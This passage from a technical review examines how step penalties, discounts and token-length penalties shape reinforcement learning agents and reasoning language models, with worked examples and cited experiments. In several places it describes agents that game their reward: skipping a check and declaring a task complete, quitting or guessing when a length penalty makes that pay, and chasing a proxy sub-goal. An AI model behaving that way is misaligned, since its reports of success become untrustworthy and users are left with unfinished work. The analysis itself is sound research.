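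Even a task that requires memory may not require the agent to update it. In the classic T-maze, a cue at the start shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor, so the agent only has to remember the cue. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) uses this task to compare two simple kinds of memory. A window of recent observations must span the whole corridor to include the cue, and the number of possible windows grows exponentially with the window's length. A running average of all observations keeps a faint record of the cue.

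In *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) joined many such corridors into one maze, where each corridor gives a new cue that replaces the previous one. Older recurrent networks handled this better than transformers, which often failed at anything beyond holding one cue. But as with the last-symbol machine, the agent needs only the latest cue, so a perfect score wouldn't show that it can keep a running count.

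A good score also doesn't show that training taught the network what to remember. In *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?*, Wang, He and Jin (2026) gave recurrent networks random weights, froze them, and trained only the layers that process their output. Across 18 settings of a standard memory benchmark, one frozen network scored 0.464, compared with 0.458 for a trained one, and a frozen GRU reached 89% of the trained GRU's score. A frozen network could also recall a single bit after 256 steps. Random connections can evidently preserve enough information about the past for many benchmarks. Counting may be an exception, since an earlier study they cite found that frozen networks failed at several counting tasks.

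### What restores state tracking

Allchin tried several remedies on the game that tracks the remainder after division by 5. The results are averages over three to five runs.

| Change | Share of best score | Probe accuracy above guessing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 17 points |
| An action that holds the state | 0.89 | 27 points |
| Occasional clues | 0.90 | 38 points |
| Occasional clues and a prediction loss | 0.93 | 47 points |

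The hold is an extra symbol that leaves the state unchanged. An agent that has reached the accepting state can use the hold on its own turns to stay there. The automaton is still a permutation automaton, so having a permutation automaton does not by itself make a task unlearnable.

The clues came from an extra symbol shown at every step, which identified the true state a tenth of the time and was random otherwise. The prediction loss added a training target, which was to predict that symbol before seeing it. It helped most on strings of 65 to 128 symbols, longer than any in training, where it raised the score from 0.61 to 0.80. When the extra symbol was always random, predicting it gave no benefit. Predicting the ordinary symbols didn't help in the parity and remainder-by-3 games either, and sometimes lowered the reward.

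Better or longer training can also help. With five times as much training, A2C rose from 0.51 to 0.95 on the remainder-by-3 game, but on parity it stayed at the level of random play. Potential-based shaping, with the exact value V as the potential, raised the probe's accuracy nearly as much as training the network to predict the true state. Both the shaping and the state prediction require the designer to know the hidden state already.

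Limiting how much a model sees at once can also help. In *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*, Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether a picture showed an even or odd number of pressed switches. A model that saw the whole picture did well with up to 10 switches, as in training, but much worse with up to 20. A recurrent model that looked at one small area at a time stayed accurate. Both models learned from worked examples rather than reward, so length pressure can't explain the first model's drop in accuracy.

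Most of these results come from very small models. Allchin's GRU has about 63,000 parameters, and the invented automata have at most 11 states. Longer strings were also harder for Qwen2.5 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters in a preliminary test where they had to act without written reasoning. Even after the models were trained to predict the state directly, their recovery on the remainder games fell from 0.48–0.62 at 8 steps to 0.13–0.25 at 24 steps, where larger models did no better than smaller ones.

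Allchin also trained the 3-billion-parameter model by PPO on an 8-step game that tracks the remainder after division by 7. An agent that remembers only the last symbol can reach 71% of the best score in this game, and one that remembers the last four can reach 96%. Five of six runs rose from a plateau at or below the one-symbol level to nearly the best score, but none stayed there, and four fell below random play. In two of the collapsed models that Allchin probed, the state was still readable, so these models had lost the ability to act on it.

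## Tasks that require several sub-goals in order

An agent can succeed at part of a task and fail at the rest. It might move a wake-up alarm but not switch off the others, or open only one of three chests. The reward then has to rank partial results against each other as well as against full success, and length pressure can change that ranking.

### More sub-goals first, fewer steps second

Most designers want an agent to complete as many sub-goals as it can, and to save steps only when doing so doesn't sacrifice a sub-goal. Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, call this ranking the natural order. They write o(s) for the number of sub-goals that hold in state s, and compare trajectories by two numbers:

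(highest o(s) along the trajectory, −length)

The first number decides, and the second only breaks ties.

Suppose a robot has to load four boxes into a van. It can load the three nearest boxes at steps 2, 4 and 6, but they then block the door and the fourth box stays outside. Or it can clear some space first and load all four, at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20. Each box earns 1 when it goes in. The natural order prefers the second plan, but some forms of length pressure reverse this:

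| Reward | Three boxes in 6 steps | Four boxes in 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per box | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| Step penalty of 0.05 | 2.70 | 3.00 |
| Step penalty of 0.1 | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| Discount, γ = 0.99 | 2.91 | 3.57 |
| Discount, γ = 0.95 | 2.58 | 2.31 |

The fourth box adds 1 to the reward and 14 steps to the trajectory, so the hasty plan becomes better once the step penalty exceeds 1/14, or about 0.071. With a discount, it becomes better when γ falls below about 0.965.

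Under a step penalty of c, an extra sub-goal is worth completing only if it takes fewer than 1/c steps, so an agent may leave one undone even when nothing blocks it. As with quitting, a discount never has this effect when every sub-goal earns a positive reward. It can make a less complete plan score higher only when the fuller plan delays the other sub-goals, as clearing space in the van does.

If the designer knows the maximum length of an episode, they can set the step penalty low enough that the agent gains nothing by skipping a sub-goal to finish sooner. With a limit of H steps, two trajectories differ in length by fewer than H steps, so a penalty of 1/H per step can't outweigh a sub-goal worth 1. For a limit of 50 steps, that penalty is 0.02 per step.

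### A length penalty that never exceeds one sub-goal

Shuhailo and colleagues propose a reward that needs no limit on length. At step t, counting from zero, the agent earns

o(sₜ₊₁) − o(sₜ) + δ/(t + 2) − δ/(t + 1)

The first two terms reward the change in the number of sub-goals. The other two contain a positive constant δ, which must be smaller than the smallest possible difference between two values of o. When o counts sub-goals, δ must be below 1.

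Over n steps without a discount, most terms cancel, as they do in potential-based shaping, and the return is

o(sₙ) − o(s₀) + δ/(n + 1) − δ

In effect, the agent gets a bonus of δ/(n + 1), which shrinks as the trajectory grows, minus a constant. The first step lowers the return by δ/2, the second by δ/6 and the third by δ/12, and the total reduction never reaches δ. The length penalty can therefore never outweigh the reward for a sub-goal. With δ = 0.9, the van plan that delivers three boxes has a return of 2.23, and the one that delivers four has a return of 3.14.

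However, the formula uses o(sₙ), the value of the last state, while the natural order uses the best state along the way. If an agent completes four sub-goals and then undoes one, the natural order counts four and the formula counts three. Shuhailo and colleagues present the reward as preserving the natural order, but this is true only if every trajectory ends in its best state, for instance because the agent can't undo a sub-goal. The reward would preserve the order in general if it counted only increases in the best value so far and kept the δ terms.

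The designer may not want that repair. A search program can return the best state it found, so only that state matters. But for a household robot, the final state of the house matters, so putting a mug on the table is useless if the mug doesn't stay there.

The tie-break also becomes very weak in long trajectories. With δ = 0.9, finishing in 10 steps instead of 11 is worth 0.007, and finishing in 100 instead of 101 is worth 0.00009. Noise in training could easily hide a difference that small.

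### Nine rewards on nine kinds of planning problem

Shuhailo and colleagues compared nine rewards on nine kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including stacking blocks, delivering packages and operating satellites. They trained a small network with PPO and changed only the reward. The agent went through the set of problems ten times, with 30 seconds for each attempt. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over the nine kinds and three training runs.

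| Reward | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Sub-goals at the end, plus potential-based shaping | 41.6% |
| Sub-goals at the end | 40.4% |
| Change in sub-goals at each step | 39.5% |
| Sub-goals at the end, minus a step penalty | 39.1% |
| Change in sub-goals, plus the δ terms | 38.9% |
| Change in sub-goals, minus a step penalty | 38.6% |
| Increases in the best value so far | 32.6% |
| Relative change in sub-goals | 28.1% |
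| Learning from pairs of better and worse trajectories | 23.5% |

The top six scores are within 3 points of each other. Adding a step penalty lowered the share of problems solved by 1.3 points when the reward came at the end and by 0.9 points when it came at each step. Without a discount, those two rewards differ only by a constant, yet their scores differed by 0.9 points, so drops this small are weak evidence that the penalty hurts.

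The penalty's effect also varied by domain. When Shuhailo and colleagues added it to the step-by-step reward, the agent solved more problems in five of the nine domains and fewer in four. Most of the average drop came from stacking blocks, where success fell from 60.7% to 54.3%. With the reward at the end, most of the drop came from a domain about planetary rovers, where success fell from 56.4% to 48.3%. Success on the rover problems did not fall with the step-by-step reward. The size of the penalty would matter here, but the paper describes it only as a positive constant.

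Agents trained with the δ-term reward, which comes closest to the natural order, solved no more problems than agents trained with simpler rewards. Agents trained with potential-based shaping solved the most, but their solutions were often much longer. A reward can therefore rank finished trajectories correctly and still be a poor guide for learning to produce them. Shuhailo and colleagues used every problem for training, so the experiment measures only how well the agents learned a fixed set of problems.

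### A tax on every extra turn

The AppWorld experiments of Ma and colleagues test length pressure more directly, and with much larger effects. Each AppWorld task comes with automatic checks, such as whether the wake-up alarm has the right time. Ma and colleagues run these checks after every turn and write Φₜ for the share that pass after turn t. The turn then earns a progress reward of

rₜ = 0.5 × (Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁)

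Looking something up earns 0, changing the right alarm earns a positive reward, and undoing the change loses that reward. The reward counts only checks that fail at the start, so the total score of an attempt with T turns is R + 0.5Φ_T, where R is 1 for complete success. Every success scores 1.5 and every failure at most 0.5. Completing more checks raises the score, and the number of turns doesn't affect it.

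Length enters when the method divides credit among turns. Each turn's credit is the sum of two parts. One compares the whole attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the task, as GRPO does. The other compares the return from that turn onward,

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(T−t) r_T + γ^(T−t) R

with the average over all turns of all attempts at the task. Only this second part contains γ.

Ma and colleagues prove that discounting then penalizes every extra turn. If the agent inserts a turn that leaves the apps unchanged, all later rewards arrive one turn later, so every earlier turn loses a fraction 1 − γ of the credit it had from those rewards. This loss is 5% at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1.

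In the alarm example, the agent reads the list of alarms, moves the wake-up alarm, switches off two others and declares the task complete. At γ = 0.95, reading the list has a return of 1.27. If the agent reads the list a second time before changing anything, the return of the first reading falls to 1.20. A useful extra turn, such as checking which of two alarms the user meant, causes the same reduction, so it has to raise the expected later reward by more than about 5% to be worth taking.

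With γ = 0.95, trajectories were 9% shorter than GRPO's for the 4-billion-parameter model and 20% shorter for the 9-billion-parameter model. With γ = 1, they were about as long as GRPO's. The discount also lowered success. For the 9-billion-parameter model, success fell most on medium tasks, from 78.7% to 64.8%, while the average attempt shortened from 21.5 turns to 18.0.

Ma and colleagues also varied where the discount applied and repeated the comparison with GiGPO. In this experiment, GiGPO compared turns at which attempts had passed the same checks. The table gives success rates on the standard test.

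| Method | Discount of 0.95 applies to | 4 billion | 9 billion | 35 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProCredit | Nothing | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| ProCredit | Groups in which all attempts succeed | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
| ProCredit | All groups | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |
| GiGPO | Nothing | 64.7% | 75.3% | 74.4% |
| GiGPO | All groups | 64.5% | 69.8% | 57.0% |

GiGPO lost almost no points with a 4-billion-parameter model but more than 17 with a 35-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues used the same discount for their ALFWorld agents.

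The second row is most interesting to a designer who wants to use length only as a tie-break. When all attempts at a task succeed, they are tied on sub-goals, so preferring the shorter ones follows the natural order. Yet using the discount only in those groups still lowered success by more than 4 points for the two larger models, probably because one network handles every task. If it learns to skip a second look on tasks that don't need one, it may also skip it on tasks that do, even when attempts are ranked correctly within each task.

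This would also help explain why the losses grew with model size. Larger models succeed more often, so more of their groups consist entirely of successes, and the discount has the most influence in those groups. But the figures are noisy. With the discount in all groups, the largest model's results varied by about 7 points between runs.

### Mixed discounted and undiscounted credit

The experiment doesn't show how much of the harm comes from discounting itself, because the two parts of the credit optimize different objectives when γ = 0.95. The comparison between whole attempts uses undiscounted scores, while the comparison between turns uses discounted returns. Ma and colleagues point out that the two objectives agree only when γ = 1.

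The two parts can push in opposite directions. For example, a group might contain two 40-turn attempts, one that passes no checks and one that passes them all on its last turn. The whole-attempt part gives every turn of the successful attempt +0.71. At γ = 0.95, the turn part gives its first turn −0.12 and its last turn +1.17. Together, the two parts reinforce the last turn about three times as strongly as the first, although the first may have been just as necessary. At γ = 1, all 40 turns get the same credit.

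Both attempts in this example have the same length, so neither is preferred for being shorter. The discount only moves credit towards later turns, which did no clear harm in Allchin's fixed-length games. The preference for short attempts is therefore the more likely cause of the problem in AppWorld, though Allchin's agents were tiny networks playing simple games.

A cleaner test would discount both the credit and the comparison between whole attempts. The agent would then pursue a single objective, though one that favours short attempts even more, because the comparison would also favour them. Another test would leave the credit alone and subtract a small step penalty from the score of successful attempts. Ma and colleagues tried neither, so their result is strong evidence against the combination in common use, but weaker evidence about step penalties or discounting in general. They note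 that two other works from 2025 also advise against a discount in group-based training over many turns. One of these is GEM, although a discount helped in its number-guessing game.

### An agent that collects too many keys

Agents can also get sub-goals wrong for reasons unrelated to length. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an early example, in which an agent moves through a maze with keys and chests. Opening a chest earns a reward and uses up a key, but picking up a key earns nothing.

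The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth fetching. An agent did very well by collecting all the keys it could see and opening chests along the way. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though it could use only half the keys. Sometimes it tried to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there.

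The agent pursued keys, a visible sub-goal, for their own sake because of the training distribution. As long as keys are scarce, collecting keys and opening chests require nearly the same behaviour, and collecting keys is easier to learn because the agent comes across keys sooner. The agent had no memory, so this looks like reacting to whatever is in view, but length pressure can't explain it. The discount factor was 0.999, and collecting useless keys delays the chests, which lowers the discounted return. The training mazes never had spare keys; if they had, a stronger discount would have penalised the habit more.

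*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of training mazes must have spare keys before agents stop putting too much effort into keys. Ordinary mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and those with spare keys had 10 keys and 3 chests. Under standard training, the share needed was about 10%. In a simpler task, in which a mouse had to go to a piece of cheese instead of the dish it usually lay on, separating the two in 1% of training levels was enough.

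A few such mazes may not help. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training mazes distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can lose at most α in average return. If α is 1%, the loss is at most 0.01, and training may stop before removing such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose finding those mazes and training on them more often. A second program selects mazes with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. When the program could calculate the best possible return exactly, its most flexible version prevented the failure even when only one maze in 100,000 was of the second kind. When it had to estimate that return from the agent's best attempt, the same version did worse than standard training in the keys and chests task. An agent rarely achieves a high return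 by chance in a maze with few chests, so the program had no good attempt to compare with and underestimated the regret. This is more likely in tasks with several stages, because one lucky move isn't enough to achieve a high return.

### Sokoban agents that plan under length pressure

The warehouse puzzle Sokoban provides contrary evidence. The agent pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. It cannot pull boxes, so a box in the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable. The agent often has to leave the easiest box until later because putting it on its target would block the way for another.

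Two groups trained agents on this game and then looked for plans inside the networks. They are Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, and Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Both used length pressure:

| Setting | Bush and colleagues | Taufeeque and colleagues |
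|---|---|---|
| Each step | −0.01 | −0.1 |
| Box onto a target | +1 | +1 |
| Box off a target | −1 | −1 |
| All four boxes on targets | +10 | +10 |
| Discount factor | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Step limit in training | 115 to 120 | 91 to 120 |

The network design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), which used a step penalty of 0.01. Taufeeque and colleagues used 0.1, but in both studies the discount matters more than the penalty. On a level that takes 30 steps, γ = 0.97 reduces the bonus for finishing from 10 to 4.1. The discounted step penalties add up to 2.0 in Taufeeque and colleagues' study and 0.2 in the 2019 study.

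These rewards mostly preserve the natural order because the agent can't end an episode by giving up and the bonus for finishing is large. With a limit of 120 steps, a penalty of 0.1 per step and no discount, an agent that places three boxes and blocks the fourth ends with 3 − 12 = −9. An agent that solves the level on the last step ends with 14 − 12 = 2.

On unusually long levels, the discount can still give a partial solution a higher return than a complete one. Suppose one agent places three boxes at steps 5, 8 and 11 and then gets stuck, while another places its boxes at steps 30, 60, 90 and 100 and solves the level. With γ = 0.97 and a step penalty of 0.1, the first has a return of −0.8 and the second −2.0. Most levels are much shorter, and the median solution in the training set takes 30 steps.

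A Sokoban agent cannot choose to end a level early, whereas the model in AppWorld decides when to declare a task complete. Skipping a necessary push gains the Sokoban agent nothing, because the level and the penalties continue. The AppWorld agent can skip a check, declare success and often be right. This difference may explain why discounts of similar strength had such different effects, though the agents also differed in almost everything else.

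### What counts as evidence of a plan

An agent might solve levels through a large collection of good habits, without planning. Bush and colleagues therefore count an agent as planning only if it forms a sequence of future actions, evaluates their consequences, and acts on the result.

To find such plans, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes on the network's internal numbers. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. In the network's second layer, the probe scored between 0.91 and 0.93 for each direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe given only the square's contents scored between 0 and 0.31. Drawn on the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and sometimes changed when the initial route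 would not have worked.

Like Allchin, they edited the agent's internal numbers to test whether it used the information the probe found. They built levels with a short and a long route, then changed the numbers to represent the long one. The agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with about 30% after random edits of similar size. Edits to a box's planned route worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

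Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder version of this test on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted more than 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited a box's planned direction, the agent's action changed to match in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82% when they counted an edit as successful if any of the other directions worked without obviously trapping the box. The agent often ignored edits that would have ruined the level, and when they stopped editing, it usually returned to a better plan.

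The two groups disagree about how the agent chooses its plan. Bush and colleagues interpret the changing routes as a search that evaluates alternatives. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each competing plan and found none, so they conclude, with low confidence, that the agent improves one plan instead of comparing several. Either way, the agent uses a representation of pushes far in the future, which it would not need if it only pushed the nearest box out of habit.

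Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a network without memory, which sees only the current grid. A probe could read its future box moves almost as well as those of the network with memory. The whole puzzle is visible in Sokoban, so an agent without memory can work out a new plan at each step. The memoryless network solved 59% of the medium-difficulty levels, compared with 77% for the network with memory.

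These agents show that length pressure doesn't always produce reactive behaviour. Neither group trained an agent without that pressure, so the results don't show that it helped. The tasks also didn't require the agents to look for hidden boxes or remember where they had been.

### Pausing before the first push

The agent's remaining mistakes resemble a shortcut that pressure to finish quickly might encourage, which is completing an easy sub-goal before the plan is ready. When Taufeeque and colleagues made the agent wait for six steps at the start of each level, giving the network more time to compute, its success rate rose by 4.7%. On the levels that it solved only with this extra time, the agent had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it did not wait.

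The agent had partly learned to prevent this by itself. In some levels, it walked in a circle back to where it started without touching a box. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level, when a wrong push does the most damage. The agent paced like this even though each step carried a penalty of 0.1 and delayed all later rewards, which seems like a reason for training to remove the behavior.

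Several findings suggest that the agent paces to gain time for planning:

- Its plans were worse than usual when a circle began, and improved 60% faster per step during circles than at comparable moments outside them.
- Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.
- When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed the same path for at least the next 30 steps in 60% or more of the levels.

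They also trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still shrank, the agents stood still more and walked in fewer circles, while the total number of steps spent on both stayed about the same. The agents still walked in some circles, possibly by accident.

A six-step pause at γ = 0.97 multiplies all later rewards by 0.83 and adds step penalties, so pausing on a level that the agent would solve anyway lowers its return. Under this reward, the best policy is to pause only when a hasty push is likely to ruin the level. With a stronger discount, even some of those pauses would lower the return, and the agent would do better to push the first box immediately despite the risk.

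## Length penalties on the written reasoning of language models

A language model gains time to plan by writing, much as the Sokoban agent did by pacing around the grid. The model does a limited amount of computation for each token and can use everything it has written so far, so writing more lets it do more computation. Developers train models to write out long reasoning before they answer, and then often penalize the length of that reasoning.

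### Reasoning as a trajectory of tokens

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) treats each maths problem as an MDP. The state is the problem plus the tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the reward comes at the end, when a program checks the answer. Each attempt is a trajectory, often thousands of tokens long.

Suppose a baker makes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 70 rolls and packs the rest in pairs. To find the number of pairs, the model has to reach three sub-goals in order: 12 × 8 = 96, 96 − 70 = 26 and 26 ÷ 2 = 13. It tracks state by writing down 96 and 26, which it can use in later steps. Search corresponds to trying a method, finding that it fails and trying another, which matters more in competition problems.

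A penalty on tokens can discourage all three. *Selective Latent Thinking* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much models depend on written results. It replaced short pieces of a 4-billion-parameter model's reasoning with compressed internal vectors. Accuracy on GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with large numbers, fell from 54.7% to 17.3% when the pieces were chosen at random, but only to 51.8% when every number was left as text. However, the second version kept about 80% of the original length on that test, compared with about 30% for the first.

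### The reward formulas

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, write most length penalties in one form:

reward = C + λS

C is the reward for correctness, S is a term that depends on length, and λ sets how much length counts and for which answers. In the main variants below, L is the number of tokens in the answer, M is a token limit, and s is the share of attempts at the same problem that succeed.

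| Variant | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear penalty on all answers | 1 − λL | −λL |
| Truncation | 1 if L ≤ M, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Linear penalty on correct answers only | 1 − λL | 0 |
| Penalty scaled by difficulty | 1 − λsL | 0 |

With λ = 0.0001 and a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer of 6,000 tokens scores 0.4 under either linear penalty and 0 under truncation, because it exceeds the limit. If a quarter of attempts at the problem succeed, the same answer scores 0.85 under the difficulty-scaled penalty. Liu and colleagues' own method, LASER, gives correct answers a bonus of 0.5 if they stay within a target length, so a long correct answer still scores higher than a wrong one.

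None of these formulas can distinguish a concise solution from a lucky guess. When a model suggests search queries, for example, a short output may mean that the user's intent was obvious, or that the model ignored the input and guessed something popular. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes such a model, gives this ambiguity as a reason not to use the same penalty for every task.

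### When guessing scores better than reasoning

Xie and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, with a penalty of 0.005 per token on both correct and wrong answers. The table gives results on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The last column shows the accuracy minus the average penalty.

| Training steps | Accuracy | Tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
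| 0 | 53.9% | 78.4 | 0.147 |
| 30 | 41.6% | 48.2 | 0.175 |
| 50 | 35.6% | 29.4 | 0.209 |

The reward rose as accuracy fell, so training was optimizing the reward as defined. When Xie and colleagues taught the same model to answer without any reasoning, it got 21.2% right, which would earn about 0.21 before any length penalty on the answer itself. Under this reward, guessing would earn more than reasoning at the original length, much as an agent can earn more by quitting than by trying when a step penalty is too high. This result comes from a single penalty weight, tested as a baseline for a rival method, and a smaller weight might have reduced accuracy much less.

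*Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) derives the best length in general. If Acc(L) is the accuracy after L tokens, the best length under a linear penalty on all answers is where

Acc′(L) = λ

The model should stop reasoning when another token would add less accuracy than the per-token penalty λ subtracts. Any penalty therefore stops the reasoning before accuracy has levelled off, but the loss may be small. Suppose accuracy after L tokens is 0.9(1 − e^(−L/1000)), which levels off at 90%. At the best length, accuracy is then 10 percentage points below that level if λ = 0.0001, but only 1 point below if λ = 0.00001.

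### Is discounting safer?

The next table compares a per-token discount with the linear penalties on three invented problems, with λ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.9999. Accuracy follows the same kind of curve on all three, but on the slow problem it takes five times as many tokens to rise as far.

| Problem | Best length, penalty on all answers | Best length, penalty on correct answers | Best length, discount |
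|---|---|---|---|
| Levels off at 90% | 2,200 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Levels off at 9% | 0 | 2,200 | 2,400 |
| Levels off at 90%, slow | 2,900 | 4,000 | 5,500 |

With a length penalty on all answers, the best policy on the second problem is to write nothing, because the penalty for even the first token outweighs the accuracy it adds. A discount avoids this, since lowering the chance of success by a constant factor doesn't change the best length. The same is true of a linear penalty on correct answers only, so the protection comes from not penalizing failures rather than from discounting. Difficulty remains a problem under a discount, where the best length for the slow problem gives 60% accuracy instead of 90%.

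Little direct evidence bears on this argument. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, reports that nearly all training software for language models sets γ = 1 and that hardly anyone has explored lower values to control length. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discounts only the reward for correctness, and only over reasoning tokens, so the model has no incentive to drop formatting or cut its final answer short. Its discounted runs also get more attempts per problem, to match the total number of training tokens, and the extra attempts could help by themselves.

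Fatemi and colleagues advise against lowering γ in PPO because it disturbs the value estimates. The AppWorld experiments with ProCredit are also evidence against discounting, although the discount in those experiments applied to turns and to only part of the credit. A fair test would compare a discount with a linear penalty on correct answers at equal average length.

### Hard problems and long correct answers

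A fixed penalty per token reduces the reward more on problems that need longer answers. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Fatemi and colleagues found that correct answers averaged 3,518 tokens on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 7,462 on the much harder AIME 2024. At these lengths, a penalty of λ = 0.0001 per token would reduce the reward for a correct answer by 0.35 on MATH-500 and 0.75 on AIME 2024.

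To calculate the length penalty's effect within a group of attempts, suppose two of eight attempts at a hard problem succeed, one in 4,000 tokens and the other in 8,000, and the penalty applies only to correct answers.

| Attempt | Reward | GRPO advantage without penalty | GRPO advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.6 | +1.62 | +2.34 |
| Correct, 8,000 tokens | 0.2 | +1.62 | +0.47 |
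| Wrong (six attempts) | 0 | −0.54 | −0.47 |

The longer solution gets less than a third of the reinforcement it would otherwise have had. If the only solution took more than 10,000 tokens, its reward would be negative, and training would discourage the one attempt that worked.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, call this a mismatch between difficulty and penalty. They also point out that wrong answers distort the comparison. Before division by the standard deviation, the advantage of a correct answer is

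(1 − s) − λ(L − s × average length of the correct answers)

In the example, s is 1/4 and the correct answers average 6,000 tokens, so the formula compares each one with 1,500 tokens. Even the shorter solution counts as 2,500 tokens too long. GRPO's division by the standard deviation partly hides this, which is why the shorter solution still gains in the table.

Correct answers receive the largest length penalty only because wrong answers are not penalized for length. Fatemi and colleagues found that wrong answers were even longer, at 11,519 tokens on MATH-500 and 14,269 on AIME 2024, so a length penalty on all answers would usually reduce the reward for wrong answers more.

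Peng and colleagues' remedy, DDCA, compares the length of each correct answer only with the lengths of other correct answers. It also multiplies the length term by s, which nearly removes the term on hard problems. They trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model in three ways. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens in brackets, from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Test | No length term | Linear penalty | DDCA |
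|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 85.1% (1,921) | 76.1% (421) | 85.0% (1,211) |
| MATH-500 | 86.1% (4,166) | 84.3% (3,069) | 86.2% (3,248) |
| AMC 2023 | 76.1% (6,953) | 74.5% (5,336) | 76.3% (5,556) |
| AIME 2025 | 25.0% (11,202) | 23.3% (10,160) | 26.5% (9,616) |

DDCA did better than the linear penalty on every test, but the mismatch doesn't explain the pattern of losses. The linear penalty lowered the score by 9 points on GSM8K and by less than 2 on AIME, where the loss should have been largest if the mismatch were the main problem. One likely reason is that on easy problems most groups contain only correct answers, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so even a small penalty has a large effect in those groups. The linear-penalty run used GRPO, while the other two used a method without this division, so the comparison may partly reflect that difference.

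Truncation hurts the hard problems instead. Liu and colleagues trained the same model with two token limits:

| Limit in training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.9% | 28.9% |
| 8,192 tokens | 81.8% | 24.8% |
| 4,096 tokens | 77.7% | 19.2% |

More than 75% of the responses to AIME problems exceeded 8,192 tokens, compared with 15% on MATH-500. Unlike a token limit, a linear penalty also rewards shortening responses that already fit within the limit.

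### Collapse to short answers

Some length penalties shorten answers with little loss of accuracy at first, but badly damage the model's reasoning as training continues. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps under different rewards. One reward penalized every answer by an amount that rose linearly with its length, to 0.3 at the maximum length. After 400 steps, the model's answers to MATH-500 had shrunk from 5,553 tokens to 3,279, and accuracy had slipped only from 88.8% to 86.8%. After 1,200 steps, answers were down to 561 tokens and accuracy to 68.0%, a loss that a 400-step run would not have revealed.

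All eight rewards with a gradual length term on wrong answers led to collapse, compared with one of the six others. The cause appears to be the same one that can teach an agent to quit. When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, even a tiny length penalty strongly favours the shortest attempt, and this preference doesn't weaken as the answers become nearly equal in length. Shorter reasoning then produces more failures, and so more groups in which every attempt fails. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed 3.75, although Lee and colleagues describe the advantages as growing without limit.

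Lee and colleagues also report collapse when the weight on wrong answers was only 0.01. However, the formula printed for those runs gives longer wrong answers a higher score, which contradicts the explanation. The results from the plain linear penalty are therefore better evidence.

Applying the length penalty only to correct answers partly protects accuracy. A group of answers that are all wrong then has no effect on training, and a short answer earns no extra reward unless it is correct. But among correct answers, the reward still favours the shortest, however small the difference. Of two runs with this reward, one ended at 84.4% accuracy with 2,255 tokens and the other at 59.6% with 591. Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, also reduces the weight on length whenever accuracy drops. It reached 88.4% with 2,134 tokens, though accuracy on the hardest fifth of difficulty levels fell from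 78.4% to 74.6%.

Penalizing the length of wrong answers doesn't always shorten them. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, trained Qwen3-4B with a strong linear length penalty on all answers. Its responses first became shorter and then grew again, mainly because wrong answers got longer. He and colleagues suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to finish a solution. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, applied a length penalty to wrong answers only when they came close to a 16,000-token limit, and reduced the same penalty for correct answers to hard problems. Their 15-billion-parameter model produced outputs 30% to 50% shorter than it did before any reinforcement learning, and it did better on four tests. Because that baseline had no reinforcement learning at all, the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's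 effect.

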